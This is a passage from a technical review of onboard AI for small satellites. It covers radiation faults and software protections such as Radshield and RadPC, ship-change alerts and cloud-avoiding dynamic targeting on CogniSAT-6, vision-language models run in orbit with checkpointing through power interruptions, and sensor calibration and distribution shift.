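A current monitor cuts the power when a chip draws too much current, which can stop a latch-up before it does damage. The limit must be low enough to catch small latch-ups but high enough that ordinary computing doesn't trigger restarts.

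Running a program twice reveals an error if the answers differ, at twice the time and energy. Triple redundancy uses three copies and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each copy has a probability *p* = 0.001 of being wrong, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is about three in a million. But this assumes that the voter never fails. A voter that fails once in 100,000 votes causes more failures than the three copies do. The copies' errors must also be independent. A corrupted input or a badly trained network defeats the scheme because all three copies will give the same wrong answer.

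*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) proposes a partial remedy for neural networks, which is to adapt the weights in training so that the network tolerates flipped bits. Most of the extra work happens on the ground, but such training does not help if the computer crashes.

### Radshield

Radshield is software that adds latch-up detection and triple redundancy to ordinary Linux computers. On a recent chip, a latch-up may add only 0.07 amperes, while the normal current of a phone-type processor varies between 1.7 and 4.5 amperes. Wang and colleagues therefore look for latch-ups only when the computer is idle:

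1. Radshield waits for an idle moment, or pauses long-running programs for three seconds every three minutes.
2. A simple linear model, trained on an identical computer on the ground, estimates the current from counts of the processor's activity.
3. Radshield compares the estimate with the measured current.
4. If the measured current is more than 0.055 amperes too high for over three seconds, Radshield restarts the computer.

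The team tested this for 960 hours on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a small hobby computer, using a variable resistor to simulate a latch-up every half hour by adding 0.07 amperes. Radshield missed none of them, while the best fixed limit missed 38%. With about 1,900 trials, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 0.2%, at least for latch-ups that resemble the simulated ones. The team expects about one needless restart every 22 hours, which is acceptable for many image-processing computers but awkward for one that has to keep an antenna pointed at the ground.

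To protect against upsets, Radshield runs three copies of a program at the same time on separate cores. The cores share a cache, so one flipped bit there could corrupt the results of all three. Radshield prevents this by scheduling the copies so that they don't use the same cached data and by clearing the cache between steps. An image-matching program took 1,019 seconds this way, compared with 2,514 seconds for three runs one after another. The neural network in the tests gained less. It ran faster than three separate runs but used more energy, because it needed so many cache clearings.

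The team also flipped random bits in the image-matching program, in 20 runs with each method. Three of the unprotected runs silently gave a wrong answer, and none of the Radshield runs did. This is weak evidence, because even if Radshield made no difference, all three silent errors would fall in the unprotected runs about one time in nine.

Radshield has flown, but neither of its two deployments had caught a radiation error when the team reported on them. The latch-up detector was running on a small satellite in low orbit, in a monitoring mode that did not let it restart the computer. The redundancy software was running on a Mars rover's Snapdragon processor.

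Radshield doesn't protect the kernel, the core of the operating system. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little because their test programs spent only about 0.01% of their time there. *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers put three small Linux computers, including the same Raspberry Pi model, in a proton beam and traced 133 system failures to particular parts of the kernel. In the same campaign, the Raspberry Pi's test programs caught only six silent errors in their own data. Running time is a poor measure of the risk because the kernel's data stay in memory whether or not its code is running.

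In three of the failures, the computer could not recover by itself because it needed its damaged storage system to do so. The computers had no error correction and ran under heavy load, so these counts do not predict failure rates in orbit. But they suggest that three copies of a program on one kernel are less independent than they look.

### RadPC, a fault in orbit and its copy on the ground

RadPC, a computer from Montana State University, shows that voting can also fail on the station. It uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits are set by the contents of a configuration memory, so a flipped bit there can change the processor's circuits. RadPC has four copies of a processor on the chip, and a voter compares their outputs. If one copy disagrees, a small controller outside the FPGA reloads it from a clean file, and the other copies supply its data. A scrubber also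 searches the configuration memory for flipped bits and takes 23 milliseconds on average to repair one.

Two RadPC units spent 5 and 13 months on the station. A model of the radiation there predicted 8.7 flips a day in the bits that each chip's design depends on. In one unit, the voter repeatedly triggered repairs to the same processor, but the disagreement returned every time. Austin and colleagues later reproduced this cycle on the ground by corrupting the signals that the voter received from three of the processors. The voter then rejected the output of the only healthy processor and repeatedly triggered its repair. Reloading the whole chip ended the cycle.

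Given the match, a fault at the voter is a likely explanation, but not a proven one. To reproduce the cycle, the team flipped one bit after another with the scrubber paused, which is far harsher than natural radiation. Of more than 2.2 million single-bit injections, only 2.25% caused a visible fault, and RadPC recovered from all of those faults. The team could not reproduce six other faults in the configuration memory, which they attribute to radiation. Those six disappeared when the power was next switched off and on.

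### Loris, the AI computer on SpIRIT

Loris, SpIRIT's camera and AI payload, uses a commercial Jetson Nano with simpler protections. The Jetson can probably tolerate 20 krad, but Loris's designers allowed only 2 krad over the two-year mission. To stay within that limit, they built 3 mm of aluminium shielding into the frame that also carries heat away from the processor. A separate control unit on the satellite sends the Jetson its commands.

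Every 60 seconds, a program calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each important file and its backup. If a hash has changed, the program replaces that file with a good copy. If all copies are bad, it logs the error so that operators can send a new copy. Sending a large model over SpIRIT's slow uplink could take weeks.

The hashes protect files in storage, but they would not detect a bit flip in a weight after the computer had loaded it into working memory. To reduce that risk, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues planned to keep Loris switched off over the poles and in the South Atlantic Anomaly. This adds no mass, but the satellite can't use its cameras in those regions, which would rule out the main target of an Arctic mission such as DISCO2.

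When the team described the design in 2024, they were still checking the satellite after launch. All the cameras had passed their first tests and the Jetson was working well, but it was too early to tell whether the protections would be enough for two years.

### Software protection or hardened parts

There is a good case for using commercial chips with software protection on missions of a year or two in low orbit. The expected dose is well below what the tested accelerators withstand, and a restart clears most upsets. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slower than commercial chips and several generations behind them. Fuchs attributes only about 20% of satellite anomalies directly to energetic particles, so hardened parts would not address most causes. If a computer that only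 analyses images fails, the satellite can still send down ordinary pictures.

That last argument fails if the same computer also controls the power, radio or pointing. Wang and colleagues report that a latch-up damaged several commercial computers on one of their small satellites and made the satellite useless. Software cannot reliably rescue a computer whose kernel has failed, and it cannot repair a burnt-out chip. Even *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* notes that Starlink satellites use some hardened chips. Longer missions and higher orbits strengthen the case for hardened parts, because the total dose is higher and a destructive latch-up is more likely.

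The two positions are compatible if the satellite keeps these jobs on separate computers. *Towards Employing FPGA and ASIP Acceleration to Enable Onboard AI/ML* (Leon, Lentaris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a space-grade processor that supervises a commercial FPGA and a commercial AI accelerator. The FPGA handles the instruments and compresses data, and the accelerator runs the networks. If either fails, the supervisor restarts it. If it stays broken, the supervisor stores and forwards the data itself, more slowly.

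The supervisor also needs a switch that can stop a latch-up by cutting all power to the accelerator. It should keep clean copies of the software and weights, perhaps in magnetic memory (MRAM). Fuchs describes MRAM cells as largely immune to radiation, although the circuits around them are not. The supervisor could catch an accelerator that runs but gives wrong answers by regularly sending it a stored image with a known label. The network could compute important results twice. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends layered protections like these, from error-correcting memory to checks on the final output.

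Leon and colleagues tested the components' speed on the ground, but not how well the supervisor recovers from radiation faults. They also accept that cheaper missions may leave out the space-grade processor. The smallest satellites may have to leave it out because they lack the power to run it. The hardened Sabertooth computer draws about 3 watts, and IPEX generated at most 1.5 watts. A satellite of that size might instead use a small hardened microcontroller that only monitors the current, cuts the power and reloads the software.

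## Analysing images in orbit and choosing what to observe next

A computer that survives the radiation can still give a wrong answer, and the harm this causes depends on how the satellite uses the answer.

### Three levels of authority

A model has the least control when it only ranks images for downlink. A bad ranking delays a useful image, but the image stays in storage and people on the ground can still request it. The risk grows once storage is full and the satellite starts deleting images. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) points out that people on the ground also need these images to maintain the model.

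Somebody may act on an alert before seeing the image, so a false alert could send a patrol boat to an empty stretch of sea. If the model misses an event, no alert goes out, but the image may still reach the ground later and show what happened.

The model's output has the most influence when it determines where the camera points. If the satellite turns towards the wrong place, it never takes the right picture, so there is nothing to recover from storage. A satellite in low orbit may also have to choose its target within seconds, whereas an alert is usually still useful after a few minutes and a ranking can wait until the next contact.

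### Ship alerts from CogniSAT-6

Engineers have tried both alerts and pointing on CogniSAT-6, a six-unit CubeSat from Ubotica and Open Cosmos that launched in March 2024. It carries a Myriad X, the vision chip that JPL had tested on the space station.

Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, describe a program that compares two visits to the same port. Seven of the ten researchers work for Ubotica and the other three for ESA, so these are largely the maker's own results. The program works as follows:

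1. The satellite photographs the port, and a neural network marks the pixels that show ships.
2. Software calculates each ship's position, length and width, stores the list and sends it to the ground through another satellite.
3. On a later pass, the satellite makes a second list and drops any ship outside the area that both images cover.
4. A matching program pairs the ships on the two lists.
5. The satellite reports only the ships left without a partner.

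A ship that stayed at anchor should appear on both lists, so a ship that appears only on the second list has probably arrived since the first image was taken. To compare the lists, the computer also handles only kilobytes of data, whereas to compare the images it would have to hold gigabytes in memory and align the images precisely.

To match the ships, the program gives each possible pair a cost:

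cost = *d* / *D* + (difference in length) / (*a* × mean length) + (difference in width) / (*b* × mean width)

Here *d* is the distance between the two positions, *D* is the largest distance the engineers allow, and *a* and *b* are the largest relative differences in size they allow. Suppose the limits are 1,000 metres and 30%, and the first image shows a ship 200 metres long and 30 wide. In the second image, a ship of 190 by 30 metres that is 150 metres away has a cost of 0.32, while one of 230 by 36 metres that is only 50 metres away has a cost of 1.12, so the farther ship is the better match. The program then looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total cost, because matching each ship separately could pair two ships with the same one. Finally, it estimates the shift that most pairs share and discards pairs that don't fit it.

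Ubotica's team reports precision and recall above 0.8 in 11 scenarios in orbit. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the program finds. But the same paper describes the tests as seven pairs of images on the ground and three in orbit. Three pairs are enough to show that the program runs aboard, but too few to show how well it works in other harbours and weather.

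Good matching also can't make up for ships the network fails to detect. Suppose the network finds 90% of the ships in each image, independently, and the same 100 ships are at anchor in both. On average, nine of them will appear only on the second list, and the satellite will report them as arrivals.

The team also says the system can track "dark" vessels, which switch off the radio transponders that identify them. But the ground tests checked matches against transponder signals, so they could not confirm a match for a ship that sends none. Since the program compares only position and size, it cannot distinguish a ship that has stayed put from another of the same size that has taken its berth. A coastguard could use an alert from the system to decide which image to request first, but should look at the image before sending a boat.

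### Tilting forward to find a gap in the clouds

JPL used CogniSAT-6 for dynamic targeting, a task that gives the onboard software more authority. The satellite photographs the ground ahead, analyses the picture and uses the result to aim the camera during the same pass. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) explains that the satellite has only one camera, so the whole spacecraft must tilt 40 to 50 degrees forward for the first picture and then turn back to look down.

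The time available depends on how far ahead the camera sees. If *R* is the Earth's radius, *h* the satellite's altitude and *θ* the tilt, then the angle at the Earth's centre between the point below the satellite and the point it photographs is

*λ* = arcsin[(1 + *h*/*R*) sin *θ*] − *θ*

The distance along the ground is *Rλ*, with *λ* in radians. At an altitude of 500 km, the satellite moves at 7.6 km/s, but the point beneath it moves at only 7.06 km/s because it follows a smaller circle. Dividing the distance by this ground speed gives the time until the satellite is overhead:

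| Forward tilt | Distance ahead | Time until overhead | Largest shift from the Earth's rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 432 km | 61 s | 28 km |
| 45° | 522 km | 74 s | 34 km |
| 50° | 635 km | 90 s | 42 km |

The last column matters because the Earth turns while the satellite approaches. At the equator, the ground moves east at 465 metres per second, or 42 km in 90 seconds. At 60 degrees latitude, the shift is half as large. For a satellite flying south, the target drifts to the left, so the satellite has to roll by up to about 5 degrees to look at the place it photographed.

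Reading an image out of the camera normally takes minutes, so the team shortened this by reading only three of the 32 available colour bands. The first cloud detectors used several bands, which did not line up at such a steep angle, so the summer 2025 tests used a detector that needs only one broad band.

The analysis itself has to finish within six seconds:

1. Software stretches the image's contrast, a quick substitute for full calibration.
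2. A convolutional neural network marks the cloudy pixels.
3. Software averages the marks along the direction of flight, which leaves one cloud value for each position from left to right.
4. It slides a window of fixed width across these values and picks the position with the least cloud.
5. It looks up the roll angle for that position. The team calculates these angles on the ground before the pass and includes the correction for the Earth's rotation.

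Suppose the averages from left to right are 90, 70, 20, 10, 30, 80, 100 and 60% cloud, and the window is three positions wide. The third to fifth positions have the lowest average, 20%. The fourth to sixth average 40%, so a roll of one position to the left from there halves the cloud in the picture.

Averaging along the track simplifies the calculation but hides some gaps in the cloud. If the near half of the scene is overcast and the far half is clear, every position scores 50%. The scores then give no basis for rolling either way, even though a picture taken a few seconds later would be clear.

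Turning takes up most of the available time. In a test over the Democratic Republic of Congo on 1 August 2025, the satellite needed 60 to 70 seconds to reach its new orientation, so it has to begin pitching back while the network is still working. The team thinks a tilt of about 45 degrees will be enough in future. That would leave the satellite 4 to 14 seconds to settle if the turn took just as long, and a smaller turn should be somewhat quicker.

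A smaller tilt would also give the network a more detailed image. At 50 degrees, each pixel covers an area of ground about 1.7 times as wide and 2.9 times as long as when the camera points straight down. At 45 degrees, these factors fall to 1.5 and 2.3.

The network can only select roll angles from a list that engineers calculated in advance. If it mistakes snow for cloud, the satellite may photograph the wrong strip of ground, but it won't make an unplanned turn. Earth Observing-1 limited the effects of a wrong classification in a similar way.

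### What the eight flights established

The team had flown eight tests of dynamic targeting by 29 August 2025 and planned more. The tests showed that a CubeSat without a separate forward-looking camera could complete the whole sequence in time, which had been in doubt. The team published a forward image and the follow-up picture from a pass over Brazil on 17 July, but did not publish how many more usable pictures the method produces.

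In any case, eight passes would be too few to show whether dynamic targeting increases the share of pictures clear enough to use. If it raised that share from a third to half, the team would need about 130 pictures with targeting and 130 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An easier check would be to send down the forward images, have people mark the clouds, and compare the window the network chose with the one the satellite would have photographed by default.

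The gain will also vary with the weather, because the satellite can image the ground through gaps in scattered clouds, but a solid layer leaves no gaps within reach. A camera with a narrow view can gain the most because its view fits into smaller gaps.

The best evidence that choosing what to observe in orbit is useful comes from Japan's GOSAT-2, a larger satellite that measures greenhouse gases. In routine operation, it uses a separate camera to find clouds and steers its main instrument around them. Chien and colleagues describe this as effective but give no figure for the gain. Because its camera is separate, GOSAT-2 does not need the turn that takes up most of CogniSAT-6's time.

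JPL is also exploring a method in which a satellite receives cloud images broadcast by weather satellites instead of taking its own picture of the area ahead. The satellite would not have to tilt steeply, but it would need a suitable receiver, and the broadcast images would have to be recent and detailed enough to show gaps in the clouds.

Dynamic targeting may be more useful for observing rare events than for avoiding clouds. The team has also planned detectors for volcanic heat and wildfires, and a proposed radar satellite would use the method to look for ice storms. If a narrow radar beam would hardly ever cross a storm by chance, even an unreliable detector could greatly increase the number of storms the radar observes. But the sample would be biased, because the radar would mostly record the kinds of storm that the detector recognises.

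### A satellite that takes requests in English

The cloud-detection network on CogniSAT-6 performs only one task, so engineers have to load a different network to look for anything else. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, could in principle do both tasks if an operator changed its instructions, known as the prompt.

On 16 April 2026, JPL and the satellite company Loft Orbital ran Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, a general vision-language model that can run on a laptop, on Loft's YAM-9 satellite. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) calls it the first vision-language model known to have analysed images entirely in orbit. The surrounding software has three parts: one coordinates the work, one classifies and describes each image, and one answers an operator's follow-up questions.

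In *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*, Fernholz (2026) reports that the model completed tasks the researchers gave it, such as finding places where nature meets human development and identifying infrastructure around railway hubs. Getting a satellite to look for something new usually means writing commands, rechecking the flight software and uploading new programs, whereas an operator of this system edits a sentence.

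In a test on the ground, Gemma 3 put 88.16% of 7,960 images into the right category. The categories were broad, such as beach, mountain or residential area, so the score doesn't measure how well the model counts ships, finds a small bridge or describes how two objects relate. The images came from AID, a public collection of aerial pictures, and the model may have seen some of them in training.

There is much less evidence from orbit. ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (2026) reported on 1 July that the team had made only two live captures. These were a harder test than the ground images in one respect, because YAM-9's pictures were uncorrected and the team had not adapted the model to the camera. Even if the model handled both perfectly, its true failure rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had not tested prompts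 designed to mislead the model, and they ask readers to treat their work as "a feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization".

Another large model had run in orbit earlier, but without a working camera. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a model, trained on many kinds of Earth images, that a team ran on IMAGIN-e, a computer mounted on the space station. A power fault had disabled the imager, so the team uploaded stored images, and the outputs were identical to those on the ground. Like JPL's earlier tests on the station, this showed that the computer worked correctly but not that the model could interpret new images. NAVI-Orbital went a small step further because its model had to interpret two newly captured images.

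### The cost of a general model

Even small vision-language models need far more computing power than a cloud filter. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* reports that a compressed version of the newer Gemma 4 E2B used about 4 GB of memory on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The processor drew about 11 watts while working and 4 watts when idle.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best speed figures from orbit in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*. They ran Qwen3-VL 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on two satellites with larger Jetson computers. The model processed eight images in a typical three-minute session.

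These figures allow a rough comparison with Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter:

| | Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter | Small vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2.1 MB for the network | About 4 GB at peak |
| Power while working | 1.8 W | About 11 W |
| Time per image | 0.3 s | About 22 s |
| Energy per image | 0.6 J | About 250 J |
| Change of task | Upload a new network | Upload a new prompt |

The comparison is accurate only to within a factor of ten, because the right-hand column combines two models on different computers and the vision-language model's images were probably more detailed. The energy difference, however, is more than a factor of 100. IPEX, the one-unit CubeSat, would have needed its entire power supply for nearly three minutes to analyse one image. YAM-9 has a Jetson AGX Orin, a much more powerful computer than a satellite like IPEX could run.

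The model takes 22 seconds per image, so it would also exceed the six-second limit for dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6. It is therefore better suited to ranking stored images or sending alerts that can wait a minute.

A cloud filter can discard a clear image or keep a cloudy one, and both errors are easy to count on labelled images. A vision-language model can put an image in the right category and still describe a bridge that isn't there, miscount the ships or place the fire on the wrong side of the river. Its description may sound just as confident when it is wrong, and someone has to check each statement against the image to count these errors.

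These mistakes matter most when the satellite sends the description in place of the image, which the NAVI-Orbital team calls semantic compression. A 150-word description takes only about 1 KB, but nobody on the ground can check it without some version of the picture. The satellite could send a 2 KB thumbnail like SpIRIT's with every description, bringing the total to only about 3 KB. The thumbnail would have enough detail to show that a supposed flood is really a cloud, but not enough to count the boats in a harbour.

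### When the power goes off before the answer comes

A model that needs minutes per request is also more likely to lose its work to an interruption. Huang and colleagues found three causes of interruptions on their satellites. The spacecraft cuts the computer's power when the battery runs low or the computer gets too hot. Its fault protection restarts the computer after a radiation upset or a software error, as often as once a minute in the worst cases. Other equipment, such as a laser transmitter, can also take the computer's power.

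Heat can quickly stop onboard processing. On one satellite, running the model warmed the computer's enclosure from 45 to 55°C in 48 seconds, and the spacecraft then switched it off. Much bigger satellites have similar limits. Google's Suncatcher prototype, launched in October 2026, can generate up to a kilowatt, but heat and power restrict its four AI chips to about 20 minutes at a time, according to IT之家's *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026).

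In the records from the first satellite, the computer ran for an average of about 36 or 42 seconds between shutdowns, depending on the period. If shutdowns come at random and the average is 36 seconds, a three-minute request will finish without interruption about once in 140 attempts. Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter, which needs a third of a second per image, would finish about 99 times in 100, and an interruption would lose less than a third of a second of work.

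A shutdown erases everything in working memory. OrbitWeaver, written by Huang and colleagues, regularly saves the model's progress to a solid-state drive so that it doesn't have to start again. Deciding how much to save is difficult. A vision-language model first turns the image into a long series of numerical units called tokens. It then passes these and the prompt through many layers of calculation, and writes its answer one token at a time.

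The program does most of its saving in the second stage. If it saves all the intermediate results after every layer, it loses little work in a shutdown but has to write about 14 GiB per request. If it saves only after a group of tokens has passed through every layer, it writes less but may have to repeat much more work. OrbitWeaver saves each group's results after every four layers. This writes about 9 GiB and loses about a seventh as much work as waiting for all the layers. Saving progress slowed the model by less than 5% and increased energy use by less than 5%.

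After a restart, the computer has to reload both the model and the saved results, which could take up most of a 36-second window. OrbitWeaver therefore starts by loading what the calculation needs to resume, and reads the rest while the processor is working. In ground tests that replayed the satellites' interruptions, it finished requests up to four times as fast as earlier methods. In the shortest windows, some of those methods never finished, because each shutdown came before they had recovered from the previous one.

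Huang and colleagues then ran 25 requests on each of the two satellites over 72 hours. The spacecraft shut the computers down 91 times and interrupted 41 of the 50 requests, but all 50 finished. This is strong evidence that the method works on those satellites. The test measured only completion, so it provides little evidence that the answers were right. The method also depends on a solid-state drive that survives heavy writing, and almost half of the drives in HPE's first station computer failed. OrbitWeaver can detect a damaged checkpoint, but the team assumes that radiation does not damage the stored model.

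Even if the computer saves its progress, a restart while the satellite is turning towards a target may delay the answer until the satellite has passed the target. The satellite may also have to turn away to charge its battery or aim an antenna. If a model chooses the satellite's targets, the satellite should therefore have a default, such as pointing straight down, for when no answer arrives in time.

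### One promptable model or several narrow ones

Promptable models are attractive mainly because operators can give them tasks nobody thought of before launch. A prompt also uses very little uplink capacity, whereas SpIRIT would need more than 13 years to receive a 1 GB model. Narrow networks are much smaller, but for a rare event there may be too few labelled images to train one.

*Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) studied models that have to find parts of a spacecraft in images, when only the prompt can be changed after launch. The prompt's wording materially affected how well they did. Editing a prompt may therefore change the error rate even if the software stays the same, so operators should test each new prompt on labelled images from the satellite's own camera. This testing takes up some of the time that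 prompting saves.

Benchmarks also suggest that one model won't do every task well. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 28 tasks with satellite and aerial images and found weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. Newer models are probably better, but a satellite has to use a small one.

Flexible requests may not require a general model. Wang and Qiu (2025), in *VISO*, built a detector that takes a description in words and marks the matching objects in an image. On objects it had no specific training for, they report an average precision 34.1% higher than the best general vision-language models, with 27 times less computation. Its answers are also easier to check because a person can look at the place it marks. It can't hold a conversation about the scene, but many users only need to locate objects such as ships.

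Loft Orbital has more ambitious plans. Its head of AI, Paul Lasserre, told Fernholz that a user might ask a group of satellites to watch a border and report when "something is suspicious". This request doesn't define what counts as suspicious, so the alerts would depend on the model and might change with the wording. Engineers training a narrow detector would instead have to choose which vehicles or buildings it should find, and could then measure how often it found them.

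False alarms would be a problem even with a clear request. Suppose satellites examine 1,000 scenes, one of which contains an oil spill, and the model wrongly reports a spill in 1% of the others. Users would receive about ten false alerts for each real one. A narrow detector with the same error rate would produce as many, but it gives each image a score. Operators can therefore raise the score required for an alert until the number of false alerts is tolerable, and measure how many spills they then miss. A vision-language model can state its confidence too, but operators would first have to check how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

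Planet Labs, which also flies Jetson Orin computers, was using them for simple object detection in June 2026 while it researched vision-language models. A satellite with enough power could run a narrow detection network on every image and pass a few to a vision-language model, which would describe them for an analyst or help rank them for downlink. The analyst would still get the picture, and a wrong description would waste some time and bandwidth. There is not yet enough evidence from orbit to justify letting a vision-language model point the camera or send alerts that people act on without seeing the image.

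## Calibrating sensors in orbit and adapting models to raw data

The pixel values an onboard network receives depend on both the camera and the scene. Calibration estimates the correction that turns a sensor's raw reading into a physical quantity or a position. Computers on the ground normally apply that correction before anyone analyses the image. A satellite that analyses its own images has to apply some of the correction on board or use a model that works without it.

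### Brightness, position and attitude

Radiometric calibration deals with brightness. A camera records a number, or count, for each pixel, and engineers usually convert it with a linear formula:

radiance = gain × count + offset

Radiance measures the light arriving from one direction. Suppose the gain is 0.05, the offset is 5, and a detector marks every pixel with a radiance above 100 as cloud. A count of 1,800 gives a radiance of 95, so the detector marks the pixel as clear. If the camera has aged and the true gain is 10% higher, at 0.055, the real radiance is 104, and the detector misses the cloud because the computer still uses the old gain.

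Geometric calibration establishes where each pixel points and how the colour bands line up. *Advancements in Data Processing and Calibration for the Hyperspectral Imaging Satellite (HySIS)* (2024) reports that images from India's HySIS satellite were initially misplaced by up to 3.5 km. Engineers took 220 strips of images at different tilts to work out the instruments' actual mounting angles. *In-flight calibration of ESA Hera's HyperScout-H imager* (2026) compared the positions of stars photographed by a camera on ESA's asteroid probe Hera with their predicted positions and found errors of up to 100 pixels.

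Colour bands need aligning because many cameras record each band with a separate row of detectors, and the rows pass over a place one after another. In raw Sentinel-2 data, the bands can be misaligned by up to about 14 km, judging by the margins that *Unlocking the Use of Raw Multispectral Earth Observation Imagery* (Meoni, Del Prete and colleagues, 2023) allows.

The sensors that measure a satellite's attitude, or orientation, need calibration too. A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite turns, but it usually has a bias, a small reading that remains when the satellite is still. *LeLaR* (2025), which describes a satellite with a learned attitude controller, assumes a typical bias of about 0.1 degrees per second on the worst axis. Uncorrected, that would put the estimated attitude off by 6 degrees after one minute. The usual remedy is a filter that estimates the bias by comparing the gyroscope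 with a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. *Equivariant Filter Cascade for Relative Attitude, Target's Angular Velocity, and Gyroscope Bias* (2025) presents a recent version. Magnetometers have a similar problem because electric currents in the satellite add magnetic fields to the Earth's.

### Why most of this work stays on the ground

After Sentinel-2 images reach the ground, computers roughly align the bands, correct the brightness, realign the bands with an error of less than a pixel, and fit the image to a map, allowing for the terrain. They also convert radiance to reflectance, the share of sunlight that the scene reflects. Meoni and colleagues consider this processing too demanding for small satellites. Engineers on the ground also have the reference data and can reprocess old images when they find a better calibration.

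But engineers can estimate a correction on the ground and send it up for the satellite to apply. The linear formula takes only one multiplication and one addition per value. A line-scanning camera with 4,096 detectors in each of eight bands needs 65,536 gains and offsets, which take up only 131 KB at 16 bits each. HYPSO-1, a CubeSat that looks for algal blooms off Norway, already corrects both brightness and geometry on board with simple linear operations.

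CogniSAT-6's look-ahead tests left only seconds for analysis, so JPL's team used shortcuts. One was the single-band (panchromatic) cloud detector, which doesn't need the colour bands to be aligned. The misalignment between bands probably came from the readout timing and the slanted view. The team also modelled the misalignment and used the model to adjust the camera's settings for each picture. This worked adequately, but they want to improve it.

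Contrast stretching took the place of radiometric correction. In its simplest form, the computer calculates

stretched value = (count − darkest count) / (brightest count − darkest count)

Rescaling each image's counts to span 0 to 1 cancels any gain and offset shared by the whole image, so a 10% drift in gain makes no difference. But it also removes the scene's absolute brightness. A solid layer of cloud with counts from 3,000 to 3,400 and a cloudless landscape with counts from 500 to 1,500 both end up between 0 and 1, so the darker parts of the cloud may look like ground.

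### How a working model fails on a new camera

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Missing calibration can cause it, as can a change in pixel size, region or season.

Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*. They had trained a flood-mapping network on calibrated Sentinel-2 images with 10-metre pixels. The satellite that carried it, launched by the company D-Orbit in June 2021, had an uncalibrated camera similar to a webcam, with pixels about 1 km wide. The network's output on that camera's images was mostly noise.

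The shift can also reduce accuracy on one task but not another. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* reports results for a model trained on Sentinel-2 images and tested on images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite with 75-metre pixels. The model classified only 39.8% of image tiles correctly as cloudy or clear, worse than random guessing. Its flood maps were slightly more accurate than on Sentinel-2 images, so testing flood mapping alone would not have revealed the problem with cloud classification.

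Software checks may not reveal that a model is receiving the wrong kind of input. Φ-Sat-2's marine detector marked ordinary sea as anomalous, although Szywala and colleagues had compared its anomaly scores in a replica of the satellite's software environment with those from a ground server and found an average difference of 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program was running as designed, but it had learned from reflectance, and the real images contained radiance, which the team had only divided by 4,095 to bring it into the range from 0 to 1. Radiance depends on the height of the Sun. If the atmosphere is ignored, the same patch of sea sends back 1.7 times as much light with the Sun 30 degrees from overhead as with the Sun 60 degrees from overhead, though its reflectance is the same.

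### Training on raw images

One remedy is to train the model on raw images from the start. A new camera has none before launch, so engineers have to simulate them or borrow them from another satellite.

In *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing*, Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2025) simulated raw images by adding blur, noise and misaligned bands to high-resolution pictures of ships. They trained two detectors separately on these images and on simulated corrected ones. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the raw versions did as well as the others on F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger detector's F1 score was 0.24 on raw images and 0.38 on corrected ones. The raw version may therefore be good enough to rank images for downlink, but less suitable for alerts that need high confidence. The test images were also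 simulated, so this experiment can't show how the detectors would perform with a real camera.

In *Enhancing Maritime Situational Awareness through End-to-End Onboard Raw Data Analysis*, Del Prete, Salvoldi and colleagues (2024) detected ships in real raw images from Sentinel-2 and the French-Israeli satellite VENµS. Misaligned bands hurt detection more than noise and stripes did, because even a one-pixel shift matters for a ship about 14 pixels long. Simply shifting each VENµS band left alignment errors of more than five pixels, so they needed a slower method that matches features between bands.

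They then tested whether the satellite needed more than one band. On VENµS images, one near-infrared band gave an F1 of 0.85, and the best combination gave 0.86. On Sentinel-2 images, the scores were 0.70 and 0.74. They concluded that the gain, about 2%, did not justify aligning bands aboard a CubeSat. This conclusion is convincing for VENµS but less so for Sentinel-2, where the gain was larger but varied considerably between training runs. A single band also works only if the target stands out in it, as ships do in the near-infrared. A mission that identifies minerals or algae by their colour would still have to align its bands.

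### Retraining on the ground

Once the satellite is in orbit, its own images are the best training data. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues first tried to avoid labelling them by adjusting their colours to match Sentinel-2's and by retraining the network on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the new camera's resolution. Neither method worked well enough, so they downloaded four images, marked water, land and cloud by hand, and cut the images into 5,048 overlapping tiles for training.

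The team tested the networks on each of the four pictures in turn, after training on the other three. The retrained networks matched or beat the accuracy that the original ones had reached on Sentinel-2 images. Uploads had to go in packets of less than 500 KB, so the team sent up the smallest convolutional network, which took about 540 KB in the chip's format. It ran in orbit on a new picture and mapped the water well overall, but it wrongly marked some water in a corner that the lens had darkened. Radiometric calibration could have removed this error.

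Although there are only four pictures, each provides a lot of training data because many neighbouring pixels share a label. The Kanyini team raised cloud accuracy from 39.8% to 97.2% by retraining only the final part of their model. They tested it on the ground because a fault prevented them from running it on the satellite.

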